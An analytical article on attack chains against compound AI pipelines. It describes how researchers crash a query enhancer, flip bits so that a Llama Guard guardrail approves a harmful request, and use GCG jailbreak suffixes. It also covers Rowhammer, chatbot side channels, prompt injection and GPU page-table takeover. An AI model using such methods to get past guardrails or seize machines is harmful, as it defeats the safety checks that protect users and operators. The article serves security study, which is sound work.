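# Compound AI systems and attacks that chain software and hardware weaknesses

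## What a compound AI system is and how weaknesses in it can be chained

A compound AI system answers requests by combining several AI models with databases, tools and ordinary software. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defined the term by contrast with a single model, which only turns an input into a prediction, such as the next word of a text. ChatGPT was already a compound system in 2024, because its language model could call a web browser, a program that runs code and an image generator.

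Developers build compound AI systems because a model alone knows only what was in its training data, cannot keep one user's files from another, and is expensive to improve through more training. A compound system can fetch current documents, check who is asking, and filter the output. But Zaharia and colleagues also warned that combining parts, even just a chatbot and a content filter, can create security risks that the separate models do not have.

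Risks in a compound AI system often come from combinations of weaknesses. A bug that crashes a minor component may be only a nuisance, and a single wrong bit in memory may have no noticeable effect. An attack chain links such weaknesses so that exploiting one makes it possible to exploit the next. The chain can leak private data, produce a harmful answer or give the attacker control of the whole machine.

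### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant what the travel policy allows for hotels in Oslo and tells it to add the trip to the calendar. The request would pass through roughly the pipeline that *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical.

A request first reaches a query enhancer, which rewrites it before the main model receives it. The enhancer fills in context and drops irrelevant words. Rewriting also provides some defense against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak often depends on an exact string of words, and a paraphrase tends to break it.

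The next step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents from a database and gives them to the model along with the question. The software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with the one stored for each document, and attaches the text of the closest matches. The model can then use the current travel policy, which may not have been in its training data, but it will also use a false policy if somebody has planted one in the database.

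An agent model takes the enriched request, splits it into tasks and picks a tool for each, here the calendar. Other requests might need a code interpreter or a weather service. An answering model merges the results into one reply. Finally, a guardrail, which is a model or filter that labels requests or responses safe or unsafe, blocks the unsafe ones. The guardrail comes last in the general scheme in *Cascade*, but in the experiment Banerjee and colleagues ran it beside the answering model, and the guardrail had its own copy of the request in memory.

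All of this is only the top layer of the system. Two years earlier, much the same team had divided compound AI into three layers in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in the security field). Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) put the models, data stores and agents in the application layer; the frameworks, libraries and drivers in the software layer; and the processors, memory and links in the hardware layer.

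Every step of the employee's request depends on all three. If the enhancer, agent, answering model and guardrail are neural networks, each needs a package such as PyTorch to run it, a library such as cuDNN to do its arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), and a GPU with its own memory. Retrieval needs database software such as Redis or MySQL, and solid-state drives to store the data. The calendar tool is probably a small web service, built with a framework like Node.js or FastAPI and running on an ordinary processor. Software such as LangChain passes the request from step to step, while Kubernetes assigns programs to machines in a cluster. Data travels between chips over links called PCIe and NVLink, and between machines over a network. In a public cloud, other customers' programs may be running on the same machines.

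### Why this opens new paths

Banerjee and colleagues gave three reasons in *Cascade* for expecting trouble here that a lone model would not have.

Much of the pipeline is conventional software, such as databases, tools and frameworks, with familiar software flaws. A public catalogue lists each known vulnerability in an entry called a CVE. One old example is SQL injection, in which a database executes part of a user's text as a command. An attacker can use it to rewrite the documents that retrieval will later fetch, without having to manipulate a model at that stage.

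The inner models are also hard to reach. An outsider cannot send text directly to the answering model, because the enhancer rewrites it and the guardrail may block it. This indirection protects the model, and the same authors acknowledge that the variety of components makes compound systems robust to many single attacks. But a flaw in the surrounding software can remove the protection by crashing an intermediary or changing data after the intermediary has checked it.

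Defences trained into a model do not fix faults in the software or hardware it runs on. A guardrail classifies the numbers that represent a request in memory. If a hardware fault has changed those numbers, the guardrail classifies a different request from the one the user sent, even though the guardrail itself may be working correctly.

These arguments are about the opportunity for attacks, not how often attackers take it. For the 2024 survey, Banerjee and colleagues searched the CVE catalogue and found entries for nearly every kind of component, from LangChain, PyTorch and Kubernetes down to GPU drivers, which is decent evidence that weaknesses to chain are common. But a CVE shows only that some version of a program had a flaw, and maintainers often fix such flaws quickly. *Cascade* argues in reply that attackers have time to act before the fix arrives, and that old installations stay vulnerable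 for longer.

### Gadgets and chains

The survey aimed to bring attacks on the software and hardware layers into one scheme, because earlier surveys had mostly covered attacks on the models themselves. It places each attack in the stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of how real intruders behave. These stages run from finding a target to the final damage. The survey's main claim is that one attack often provides what another requires, such as write access to a database or knowledge of a model's design. Published attacks usually assume that the attacker already has something of this kind, and critics can fairly object that a real attacker would not have it.

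An attack gadget is one exploitable weakness, written as a pair of what an attacker needs to use it and what it gives the attacker. The 2024 survey uses "widget" for the same thing. Let C₀ be everything the attacker knows and can do at the start. A sequence of gadgets g₁, g₂, …, gₙ is an attack chain if each gadget needs only things that are in C₀ or that earlier gadgets gave. The chain succeeds if the attacker's goal is in C₀ or among the things the gadgets gave.

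A jailbreak may work only if its wording reaches the model intact. A bug that crashes the query enhancer can keep the wording intact if the system fails open, meaning that it lets requests through when a check stops working. If the system failed closed, blocking requests instead, the same crash would only cause an outage. The same CVE can therefore be a useful gadget in one company's pipeline and useless in another's, depending on how each system is designed.

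A chain can fail if the effect of one gadget ends before a later link can use it. For example, the crashed enhancer may restart, or an administrator may install a patch. Links can also fail at random. The probability that the whole chain works is the product of each link's probability of working once the earlier ones have worked, so a chain of three links at 90% each works about 73% of the time. An attacker who can retry without anyone noticing succeeds more often.

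The word "gadget" comes from an older branch of software security. By the 2000s, operating systems had begun to prevent any region of memory from being both writable and executable, so an intruder who wrote code into a program could not run it. In *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, Shacham (2007) showed how to get around this without adding any code, using a technique called return-oriented programming. The standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads, contains thousands of useful fragments two or three instructions long that end in a "return", the instruction that passes control onward. Many of these fragments are unintended. Instructions for Intel's x86 processors run together without gaps, so starting to read a byte late yields different instructions, much as "address" contains "dress". Shacham combined fragments into gadgets that each did one small job, such as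 loading a number or making a choice, and showed that these gadgets were enough to perform any computation.

The borrowed word "gadget" fits AI pipelines in that an attacker again gains power by combining pieces. It fits less well because Shacham's gadgets were code fragments rather than bugs, and he argued that any large enough body of x86 code would contain enough of them. Nobody has a comparable result for AI pipelines, where a chain exists only if the particular system happens to contain gadgets that match.

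### Where a chain starts and where it ends

What an attacker holds at the start depends on who the attacker is. In *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues distinguish three classes.

A remote attacker can send queries, and perhaps add files to the retrieval database, but cannot see the components inside. Such an attacker can use jailbreaks and crafted documents. A privileged attacker controls some part of the deployment, such as the training data, the database entries, the scheduler that assigns work to machines, or the list of tools an agent may call. A hardware attacker can observe or disturb the processors, memory and links, using methods that range from timing a shared cache to pointing a laser at a chip.

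At the other end are five security properties, any of which an attacker may want to break:

- Confidentiality: no secret leaks, whether training data, model parameters or restricted documents.
- Integrity: nobody alters the components or the data that passes between them.
- Safety: the system produces no harmful or incorrect content.
- Availability: nobody stops or delays the system.
- Authorization: nobody gains access that the owner did not grant.

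The 2024 survey had recorded only confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional properties of computer security. Safety is the most obvious addition for AI, since a chatbot can give dangerous instructions without leaking secrets or taking a server down. Breaching one of these properties can also be an intermediate step in a chain. For example, crashing the query enhancer breaches availability, though few users would mind because they still get their answers. The attacker benefits because the crash makes a safety breach possible.

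Authorization breaches are the most useful for chaining because they can move an attacker from one class to another. For example, server-side request forgery lets an outsider make a server send requests of the outsider's choosing. Those requests come from inside the network, where other machines may trust them. The 2024 survey lists one such flaw in LangChain, along with faulty access controls in Langflow and Ollama, two other tools for building or running AI applications. Written as a pair, a gadget of this kind requires only the ability to send queries and gives control over part of the deployment, so a remote attacker becomes a privileged one. Administrative rights can then move the attacker into another class by giving access to very precise clocks and to the performance counters that tally what a processor is doing, which the attacker can use to start measuring the hardware.

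The ladder is less strict than it looks, because some hardware attacks need no special rights, only co-location, which means running a program on the same physical machine as the target. A cloud customer may get that by renting capacity, yet the hardware class groups this customer with an attacker who can physically handle the machine. The 2024 survey was arguably more careful because it split the class into digital access and physical access. The split matters for chains because a software bug can give an intruder digital access to hardware, but not the physical access needed to attach a probe to a circuit board.

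### Three weaknesses that recur

**Rowhammer** flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing physically neighbouring rows. Main memory stores each bit as charge in a cell, and because the charge leaks, the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Repeatedly opening and closing one row makes the cells in adjacent rows leak faster, and a cell that loses enough charge before its next refresh changes its value. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), which summarises their 2014 discovery paper, reports errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, including every module from 2012 and 2013. As few as 139,000 activations of a row were enough to cause an error. Operating systems separate programs by controlling which memory each may write to, but Rowhammer lets a program change another program's data just by reading its own. An error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits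 with the data, is a partial remedy. The usual kind repairs one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but with three or more it may change the block to another wrong value. Rowhammer attacks have recently spread to GPU memory, where the attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also got past ECC.

**A side channel** leaks information through timing, power use or traffic rather than through the intended output. Cryptographers have long known that the power a chip draws while it encrypts can reveal the secret key. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) sorts the side channels of chatbots into three kinds, based on the time a model takes to generate its response, a shared cache, or the size and timing of encrypted packets. In the cache case, a server saves work by keeping its computations for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way, so an attacker who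 gets an unusually quick reply can tell that somebody else has sent those words. By guessing and timing, the attacker can rebuild a stranger's prompt piece by piece. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), how well this works depends on the length of the shared beginning, the size of the model, the load on the server and the hardware, and earlier work was wrong to treat all such leaks as equally exploitable. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a packet attack that needs no shared server, in which an eavesdropper on the network classifies the topic of a prompt from the sequence of packet sizes and delays as the answer streams back, without decrypting anything.

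**Prompt injection** is text from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any fetched documents as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts it should obey. A sentence in a web page or an email can therefore steer an agent that was only supposed to summarise it. Injection through a document, rather than by the person typing, is usually called indirect prompt injection, and RAG is an obvious route for it. The literature does not always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, and *Cascade* uses one term for both in places. The distinction is worth keeping because the user in a jailbreak wants the forbidden output, whereas the user in an indirect injection is usually the victim of an action they never asked for, which may be as ordinary as sending an email.

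### A chain that exists only on paper

The 2024 survey opens with an example that runs through all three layers. An injected prompt triggers a bug in a software library. The bug causes repeated access to memory next to the rows that hold a model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training has set. Rowhammer flips bits in the weights, and the altered model misclassifies an object and gives a wrong answer. As pairs, the links look like this:

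| Gadget | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Injected prompt | A way to place text in front of the model | Influence over a call to a library |
| Library bug | A call with input of the attacker's choosing | Repeated access to chosen memory rows |
| Rowhammer | Fast access, vulnerable memory, and weights in the next row | Flipped bits in the weights |
| Altered weights | Flips in bits that affect the output | A wrong answer |

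Nobody has demonstrated this chain. Banerjee and colleagues offered it as an illustration, with no experiment and no particular library bug behind it.

The least plausible step in the chain is probably the library bug, because making a program read the same data many times would not be enough. When Kim and colleagues read from a single address in a loop, they got no errors, because the memory hardware kept that row open. They also got none when successive activations of a row were more than 500 nanoseconds apart. So a piece of text would have to trigger a bug that accesses memory in a particular pattern, quickly enough and in the right place.

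The last link is also doubtful, because the survey itself reports that many large models tolerate flipped bits, especially in their early layers, and that a few flips among billions of parameters may be harmless unless they hit critical ones. An attacker would want another gadget to find those critical bits, which the illustration doesn't include.

The step from flipped bits to a worse model has experimental support. Lin and colleagues write that GPUHammer, an earlier attack on GPU memory, damaged a model's weights and lowered its accuracy. But those attackers hammered the memory by running their own program on the GPU, not by sending a prompt. Banerjee and colleagues also left out the step from prompt to hammering in the guardrail experiment in *Cascade*, and assumed an attacker who can already run programs on the same physical machine as the target.

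## A harmful request carried past a guardrail by a crash and a bit flip

In the main experiment in *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues try to get a forbidden answer out of an AI pipeline that has both a query enhancer and a guardrail. Even if an attacker has a working jailbreak, the enhancer will probably reword it until it no longer works, and the guardrail may recognise the request as harmful and block it. They propose to bypass the enhancer with a software bug and the guardrail with a memory fault, so that the jailbreak reaches the answering model word for word.

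The best version of this chain has a calculated success rate of about 75%. The calculation multiplies three numbers, only two of which come from the paper's own experiments, and assumes that some steps of the attack succeed.

### What the attacker starts with

The target runs in a cloud as a set of small services. Each service runs in its own lightweight virtual machine or its own container, a package that the operating system isolates from other programs on the same machine. The attacker can send requests like any customer and knows how the services fit together, but cannot change or retrain the models and has no administrator rights or physical access to the hardware.

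The attacker also runs code on the same physical machine as the target services, which a Rowhammer attack requires. Containers and virtual machines do not prevent this attack, because data from several customers can still be stored in neighbouring rows of one memory chip.

Banerjee and colleagues assume co-location without demonstrating it, citing earlier work on public clouds in support. Elsewhere in *Cascade*, they list co-location as one difficulty of hardware attacks and the spread of a compound system over many machines as another. For this attack, the attacker has to share a machine with the guardrail; sharing one with the database would not help.

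### Crashing the query enhancer

Besides paraphrasing, enhancers disrupt jailbreaks through retokenization, which splits the same words into different tokens (the words or word fragments a model works with). Another method, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of the request, changes random characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses.

Banerjee and colleagues also include perplexity filters, which measure how improbable a text looks to a language model. The perplexity of a text with tokens x₁, …, xₙ is

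exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. Ordinary English scores low. The jailbreak in this experiment ends in a string of unrelated word fragments, which would score very high.

The attack on the enhancer works because of fail-open design. A pipeline can answer requests without an enhancer, so developers often make it optional, and if it stops responding, the request goes straight to the next component. This is sensible if the enhancer only improves answers, since a slightly worse answer is better than none. But if the enhancer is also a defence, anyone who can crash it can disable that defence.

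Banerjee and colleagues cause the crash with a code-injection bug, which makes a program execute text from outside as code. They found such bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex (another framework for connecting models to data) and software from Hugging Face. They give no success rate for this step. They also don't compare jailbreaks with the enhancer on and off, so it is hard to say how much the crash contributes. A LangChain bug is a gadget here only if the enhancer runs an unpatched version of LangChain and passes the attacker's text to the faulty function.

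Code injection is a stronger gadget than the chain requires. An attacker who can run code inside the enhancer could presumably make it forward the jailbreak unchanged. That would work even in a system that fails closed, and it would cause no outage for an administrator to notice. Fail-open design matters most when the attacker can only crash the enhancer.

If the guardrail also failed open, the attacker could crash it and skip the memory attack. *Cascade* mentions denial of service against guardrails as an option. The hardware step is therefore mainly useful against a guardrail that fails closed, because the attacker needs that guardrail to keep running and give the wrong verdict.

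### Changing the guardrail's copy of the request

The guardrail in the experiment is a version of Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify text. Its input begins with a fixed list of unsafe categories, followed by the user's request. Developers can often add a category to such a guardrail by showing it a few examples, without retraining it.

The attack depends on the guardrail and the answering model having separate copies of the request in memory. A fault can then garble the guardrail's copy, which the guardrail can approve while the answering model receives the original. If the two models shared one copy, the answering model would also receive the garbled request, and the attacker would get an answer to some other question.

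A model receives each token as a number giving its position in the model's vocabulary. It also receives an attention mask, a list that normally has a 1 for each token the model should consider and a 0 for each filler token it should ignore. Because the list of unsafe categories never changes, the attacker can work out where in the sequence the request begins. Banerjee and colleagues tried three ways of corrupting this data and report a test set of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection.

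One way to get a harmful request past the guardrail is to change the word that gives it away, called the trigger. Flipping the lowest bit of a token's number replaces the token with a neighbouring entry in the vocabulary, which is usually unrelated. In a request for instructions to build a bomb, the flip changed "bomb" to "YT", and the guardrail classified the result as safe. This kind of flip got 82% of the requests past the guardrail.

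The attacker can also leave the word in place and change its mask entry from 1 to 0, so that the guardrail skips it. This worked for 72% of the requests. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a wrong word changes the meaning of a sentence more than a missing one does. That is plausible, since a missing word can often be inferred from the rest. But the difference is only five requests out of 50, which could easily be chance.

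Both methods have trouble with requests that contain several incriminating words, because each word needs its own flip in exactly the right place. Banerjee and colleagues hypothesize that the attacker could first run the request through an enhancer of their own to reduce it to a version with only one such word, but they did not test this.

The most successful variant does not target the trigger at all. It picks a token at random and inflates its mask entry from 1 to more than 260,000, which takes only one flip of a high bit. In a simplified form, the share of the model's attention that goes to token j is

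mⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ mₖ exp(sₖ),

where sⱼ is a score for how relevant the token is and mⱼ is its mask entry. Suppose there are 200 tokens with equal scores, so that each gets 0.5% of the attention. After the flip, the inflated token gets 99.9% and the other 199 share what is left. Every incriminating word fades at once, wherever it is. Most words even in a harmful request are harmless, so a random choice usually lands on an innocent one. This variant evaded the guardrail 94% of the time.

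The attack may not carry over to other guardrails. Some software treats any mask entry other than 0 as "on", so an inflated entry would change nothing. *Cascade* does not specify how its guardrail's software uses the mask.

The inflated token also outweighs the guardrail's list of unsafe categories. The guardrail might then output "safe", or it might output nonsense that the surrounding program treats as safe because the word "unsafe" is missing. Banerjee and colleagues do not separate the two cases. If many of the 94% were nonsense, a program that accepted only a clear "safe" would stop them.

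It is also unclear how many of the 50 requests the guardrail would have let through without a flip. In a separate test on other unsafe prompts, the intact guardrail missed 37% of those that the answering model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had failed to refuse. It probably does better on AdvBench, whose requests are blunt, but without a baseline, the evasion rates cannot be attributed entirely to the flips.

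The bit flips also seem to have been simulated. Banerjee and colleagues cite PyTorchFI, a software tool that alters values inside a running neural network, for fault injection, and they do not describe running Rowhammer themselves. Their percentages are therefore estimates of what happens once the right bit has flipped.

### Searching for a suffix

With the enhancer down and the guardrail compromised, the attacker controls the exact text that the answering model receives. The jailbreak is the harmful request followed by a gibberish-looking suffix that makes the model more likely to comply. Banerjee and colleagues found their suffixes with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for such strings automatically.

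GCG begins with arbitrary tokens after the request and a target opening for the reply, typically a phrase of agreement. It then tries to reduce the loss

−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request with its suffix and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of the target opening. A low loss means that the model is likely to start its reply that way, and a model that has started by agreeing tends to carry on. In each iteration, the method uses the gradient, an estimate of how the loss would respond to changes in each token, to shortlist replacements. It tries a number of them and keeps the best.

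The experiment used LLMart, an open-source toolkit, on prompts from AdvBench and a second collection of jailbreak prompts, and allowed up to 1,000 iterations per prompt. A search took 123 minutes on average on four Nvidia L40S GPUs, or about eight GPU-hours. The attacker can do this before interacting with the target. The searches produced suffixes for 41 of 50 requests, which matches the 82% success rate in the table in *Cascade*, though the paper's text gives 80%.

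The count of 41 probably overstates the number of reliable jailbreaks, because it appears to include every request for which the search converged, whatever the final loss. Suffixes with a loss under 1 worked dependably, even after slight changes to the request, but those with a loss above 7 rarely worked. If the loss is an average per token, as in the formula above, a loss of 1 means the model assigns each token of the target opening a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 7 means about 0.1%.

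A bigger problem is that the search needs a model's parameters, which are not listed among the things the attacker starts with. An attacker with a copy of the answering model can jailbreak it locally, with no enhancer or guardrail in the way. Attacking a cloud pipeline to reach the same model would be pointless unless the pipeline also offered something such as private data or tools.

The chain makes more sense against a proprietary model that the attacker cannot download. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that suffixes found on a public model can also work on proprietary ones. But they did not measure how many of their 41 suffixes would transfer, and the 82% is probably too high for an attacker who relies on transfer.

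### How the numbers combine

The table in *Cascade* multiplies the probability of a bit flip by the rate of guardrail evasion and by the rate of successful jailbreaks. For the inflated mask, this is 0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.75. The flip rates come from two other papers, so each variant has two results:

| Change to the guardrail's copy | Guardrail evasion | Whole chain, flip rate 97.3% | Whole chain, flip rate 99.3% |
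|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger token changed | 82% | 65% | 67% |
| Trigger's mask entry cleared | 72% | 57% | 59% |
| Random token's mask entry inflated | 94% | 75% | 77% |

These products are multiplied correctly, apart from small rounding differences. They would be the right probabilities only if the steps were independent, meaning that a request that gets past the guardrail is as likely as any other to have a working suffix.

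This assumption matters little for the inflated mask. Suppose both tests used the same 50 requests. Then 47 got past the guardrail and 41 had a suffix, so between 38 and 41 did both, or 76% to 82%. Multiplying the two rates gives 77%. For the cleared mask entry, the range is wider, from 54% to 72%.

The suffix itself is a more serious complication. In a real attack both models would receive the request with the suffix attached, but *Cascade* describes no test of the guardrail on such a request. The gibberish may make the guardrail more likely to flag the request, or it may disrupt the guardrail much as it disrupts the answering model. It would also add more harmless tokens that a random flip could land on. These effects would be easy to test, because the suffixes and the guardrail were both already available.

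The chain should also be compared with the same attack without the bit flip. If the guardrail missed 37% of the jailbroken requests by itself, as in the separate test, crashing the enhancer and adding a suffix would succeed about 0.37 × 0.82 = 30% of the time. By this estimate, the bit flip raises the success rate from 30% to 75%, though the estimate is rough because it mixes two sets of prompts. Wording alone can often get past a guardrail, so an attacker would probably try many rewordings, which take less effort, before attempting a bit flip.

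### What the borrowed flip rates measure

The 97.3% comes from research on DDR5, a recent standard for main memory. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Rowhammer attack that flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 devices tested. On one computer with default settings, the flips gave the researchers full control of the operating system in as little as 109 seconds.

The 97.3% comes from a test on a special circuit board and is not the success rate of that attack. Jattke (2025), one of the attack's inventors, describes the test in a doctoral thesis, *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*. The test hammered 1,024 rows in each of ten server memory modules. After three refresh windows (periods in each of which the memory normally recharges every row once), at least 97.3% of the rows contained a flipped bit in eight of the ten modules.

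The guardrail attack needs a flip in a particular bit, which is far less likely than a flip somewhere in memory. In another test, Jattke covered the equivalent of 256 megabytes in each of the 15 desktop modules. The modules fell into two groups that needed different attacks. One group averaged 13,050 flips per module, or about one per 165,000 bits, and the other averaged 4,989, or about one per 430,000. A bit chosen in advance would almost never flip where it happened to be stored, so the attacker would first have to find a weak cell and then get the right piece of the guardrail's data into it.

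The inflated mask has an advantage here because it works with any token in the request and with more than one of the high bits. But even if 200 different bits would work, the chance that a weak cell held one of them would be only about 1 in 800, unless the attacker could move the data.

The test board also made the attack easier to time. This kind of hammering works only if it starts at certain points in the memory's refresh schedule, and the board let the researchers choose the starting point. On an ordinary computer, the attacker has to start without knowing where the memory is in that schedule. Even with an optimised version of the attack, the chance of starting at a suitable point was about 25% for one module Jattke analysed and 56% for another.

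The 99.3% has even less to do with the chance of a flip. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in image classifiers by flipping one bit of one weight. The flip might raise a weight in the last layer from 0.75 to 1.5, which has almost no effect on ordinary pictures. The attackers then compute a faint pattern that strongly activates the neuron feeding into that weight. If the neuron's output rises to 10, the weight adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the score of the attackers' chosen class, which is usually enough to make the classifier pick it.

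The closest figures to 99.3% in that paper are 99.33% for a large collection of photographs and 99.35% for German traffic signs. In each case, the altered model put that percentage of the pictures with the pattern in the attackers' chosen class. Both figures are for a model whose bit has already flipped, so using them as the probability of the flip is a mistake.

Li and colleagues also had many more options than the guardrail attacker would have. They found 22,918 weak memory cells on two machines, and 57,574 weights in their largest model had a bit pattern that might suit the attack, so they could look for a weight and a cell that matched. They still judged the practical risk to be low, because the attacker needs a copy of the model and a place on the same machine, which may be hard to get.

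Their target also stayed in place, since weights remain in memory for as long as the model is running, while a request passes through. The attacker has to flip the bit after the guardrail's software has written the request to memory and before the model has used it. A flip that comes too early has no effect, because the incoming data overwrites it. Three DDR5 refresh windows take about a tenth of a second, and Jattke hammered each row on the desktop modules for a full second. The guardrail may well have finished with a short request by then, unless the attacker can delay the request.

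Both papers studied a CPU's main memory, but if the guardrail runs on a GPU, the request may spend most of its time in GPU memory. The DDR5 exploit also ran on a desktop workstation, according to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, whereas the guardrail would run on a cloud server. Servers normally have an additional error-correcting code in the processor. Google warns that such codes cannot reliably detect the errors an attacker causes, but they are another obstacle that the 97.3% figure does not account for.

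Leaving out the flip rate gives 0.94 × 0.82 = 0.77, the chance that the rest of the attack works once the right bit has flipped in time. *Cascade* offers some evidence for this number, despite the gaps in its tests, but none for the flip rate. If the flip worked one time in ten, the whole attack would succeed less than 8% of the time.

### The steps missing from the product

Two further steps do not appear in the multiplication at all. The chance of the whole attack is

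P(co-location) × P(crash) × P(flip) × P(evasion) × P(jailbreak),

with each probability conditional on the earlier steps. *Cascade* in effect sets the first two to 1. If an attacker got onto the guardrail's machine half the time and could crash the enhancer 90% of the time (both numbers invented for illustration), the 75% would fall to 34%.

Retrying would help with some steps more than others. Once the attacker's program is running beside the guardrail, it may stay there for many attempts, and a suffix works repeatedly until someone changes the model. The crash has to last until the request has passed the enhancer, but a cloud platform may restart the enhancer automatically within seconds. Because the fault affects only one copy of one request, the attacker has to flip another bit for every new attempt. An administrator could also notice repeated crashes or a program that continually hammers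 memory.

If a second guardrail checked the finished answer, the attacker would need another bit flip. The fault in the request would not affect that guardrail, because its input is the answer, a new text in another part of memory. The timing of the second flip would depend on how long the answering model takes.

Changing or masking a single trigger word would probably fail at that point, because a harmful answer can contain hundreds of words, many of which could give it away, and the attacker cannot know in advance where they will be. Inflating a random mask entry doesn't require knowing their positions. If this worked as well on answers as on requests, with the same optimistic flip rate, the second guardrail would lower the chain's success rate only from 75% to 69%. If the attacker could not tamper with the second guardrail and it caught 63% of what reached it, the success rate would fall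 to 28%. The value of the extra guardrail therefore depends mostly on how repeatable the memory fault is, which the experiment does not establish.

### Substitutes for each step

Banerjee and colleagues have a reasonable reply to some of these doubts, which is that the chain does not depend on any particular gadget. If the enhancer has no code-injection bug, another flaw may crash it. They list a TensorFlow calculation error that halts the program and a flaw in NLTK, a language-processing library, that lets a crafted text keep the processor busy indefinitely. Flaws in Kubernetes and SciPy are other candidates.

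This does make it more likely that at least one route exists, and an attacker needs only one. If five suitable bugs were each present in 20% of pipelines, independently of each other, then 67% of pipelines would have at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). In practice the bugs are unlikely to be independent, since a company that is slow to patch one library is probably slow to patch the others, but the defender still has to fix them all.

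An attacker could also replace the memory fault with another method. A malicious network device could alter the request on its way to the guardrail, if that copy travels separately from the one sent to the answering model. A laser pointed at the chip could flip a bit, but that requires physical access, which the experiment's threat model rules out.

The most practical substitute for hammering is probably an out-of-bounds write, a bug that lets a program write outside the memory meant for it. *Cascade* cites one in software for running Llama models. If the guardrail's server had such a bug, and the attacker could control the write, they could use it to change the request. The attacker might then not need to share a machine with the guardrail, and could run the whole chain remotely through software alone. Banerjee and colleagues did not build this version. A bug that allowed such a precise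 write might also let the attacker take over the guardrail's server, which would make it unnecessary to disguise the request.

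## From flipped bits in GPU memory to control of the whole machine

The guardrail attack in *Cascade* depends on flipping the right bit in someone else's data before the guardrail finishes using it. Researchers who study graphics processors have found an easier target, the table that determines which parts of GPU memory the attacker's own program may use. This table stays in memory as long as the program runs, and the attacker can influence where it is stored. A single flip there can give the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory and then, through a bug in NVIDIA's driver, control of the whole computer.

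This chain has run on real hardware with actual bit flips, but it works only on some graphics cards, and the attacker must already be able to run programs on the GPU.

### The first flips on a graphics card

Until 2025, nobody had made Rowhammer work on the GDDR memory of a separate graphics card. One obstacle was that a GPU takes about 300 nanoseconds to fetch data from memory, roughly five times as long as a CPU, according to Hu, Brown and colleagues in *GDDRHammer*. A program making one access at a time could make only about 100,000 in the 32 milliseconds that GDDR6 memory takes to recharge all its rows.

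The memory chips also have a defence called target row refresh, which detects heavily used rows and recharges their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers access decoy rows to hide the ones they are using to flip bits. But the decoys use up accesses too, and with enough of them to evade the defence, each row gets fewer than 6,000 activations before the next recharge. The cells that Hu and colleagues tested needed at least 8,500 to flip.

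In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) got around this by having many GPU threads access memory in parallel. They produced eight bit flips in four banks (separate sections of the memory chips) of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out.

Eight bit flips reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. A single flip can do this because computers usually store fractions with an exponent. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's highest bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can overwhelm the other values in its layer. The attacker could damage a model this way but could not read its weights or take over the computer.

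In early April 2026, three teams went much further within two days of each other, as Schneier (2026) reported in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Their attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, all corrupt the GPU's page tables.

### Why page tables are a good target

A program on the GPU uses virtual addresses, and the GPU looks up the physical address for each one in a page table. Each entry in the table holds the physical address of one page, a block of memory, along with a few settings. A program can reach only the pages in its own table, which keeps programs away from each other's data.

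NVIDIA GPUs keep page tables in the same memory chips as ordinary data, so Rowhammer can flip bits in them too. Flipping one bit of the address in a page table entry moves that address by a power of two, such as 16 MB or 4 GB. The entry then points to a different page, which may belong to another program or be unallocated.

A corrupted page-table entry is valuable to the attacker when it points to another of the attacker's page tables. The attacker's program can then edit that table as if it were ordinary data. By entering addresses of its choice, it can read or write any part of the GPU's memory.

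For this to work, a page table has to lie on a cell that flips, and the changed address has to be that of a page table. Both are too unlikely to leave to chance, so the attacker has to arrange them.

### How GPUBreach arranges the flip

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) first spent about 21 hours mapping and hammering six memory banks of an A6000 GPU to find weak cells. They found 34 bit flips, nine of which were in positions where they would change a page-table address by a useful amount.

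The attacker next has to get a page table onto one of those cells. NVIDIA's driver normally puts page tables in their own region, well away from data. When that region is full, the driver takes another from the same pool that supplies data pages, so the attacker can force page tables into the pool by filling the first region. Doing this in the obvious way would take about 256 GB of data, more than the GPU can hold. Lin and colleagues reduced this to 1 GB by making the driver use smaller pages, which need more table entries for the same amount of data.

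The attacker also needs to know when the driver is about to create a new region, which the driver does not report. But if the GPU's memory is almost full, making room for the region pushes some data out to main memory, causing a delay that is easy to measure. The attacker uses this side channel to decide when to free the page with the weak cell, so that the driver puts the new region there.

The attacker then hammers the neighbouring rows, which hold its own data. It has already written a different number into each of its pages, so if one page now contains another's number, an address has changed, and the number shows which page it points to. If the address points to an unused page or somebody else's, the attacker rearranges its data and tries again. This step worked in 44% of attempts.

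Finally, the attacker frees the page at the changed address and gets a second page table placed there. The procedure took 17 seconds on average, not counting the initial search for weak cells.

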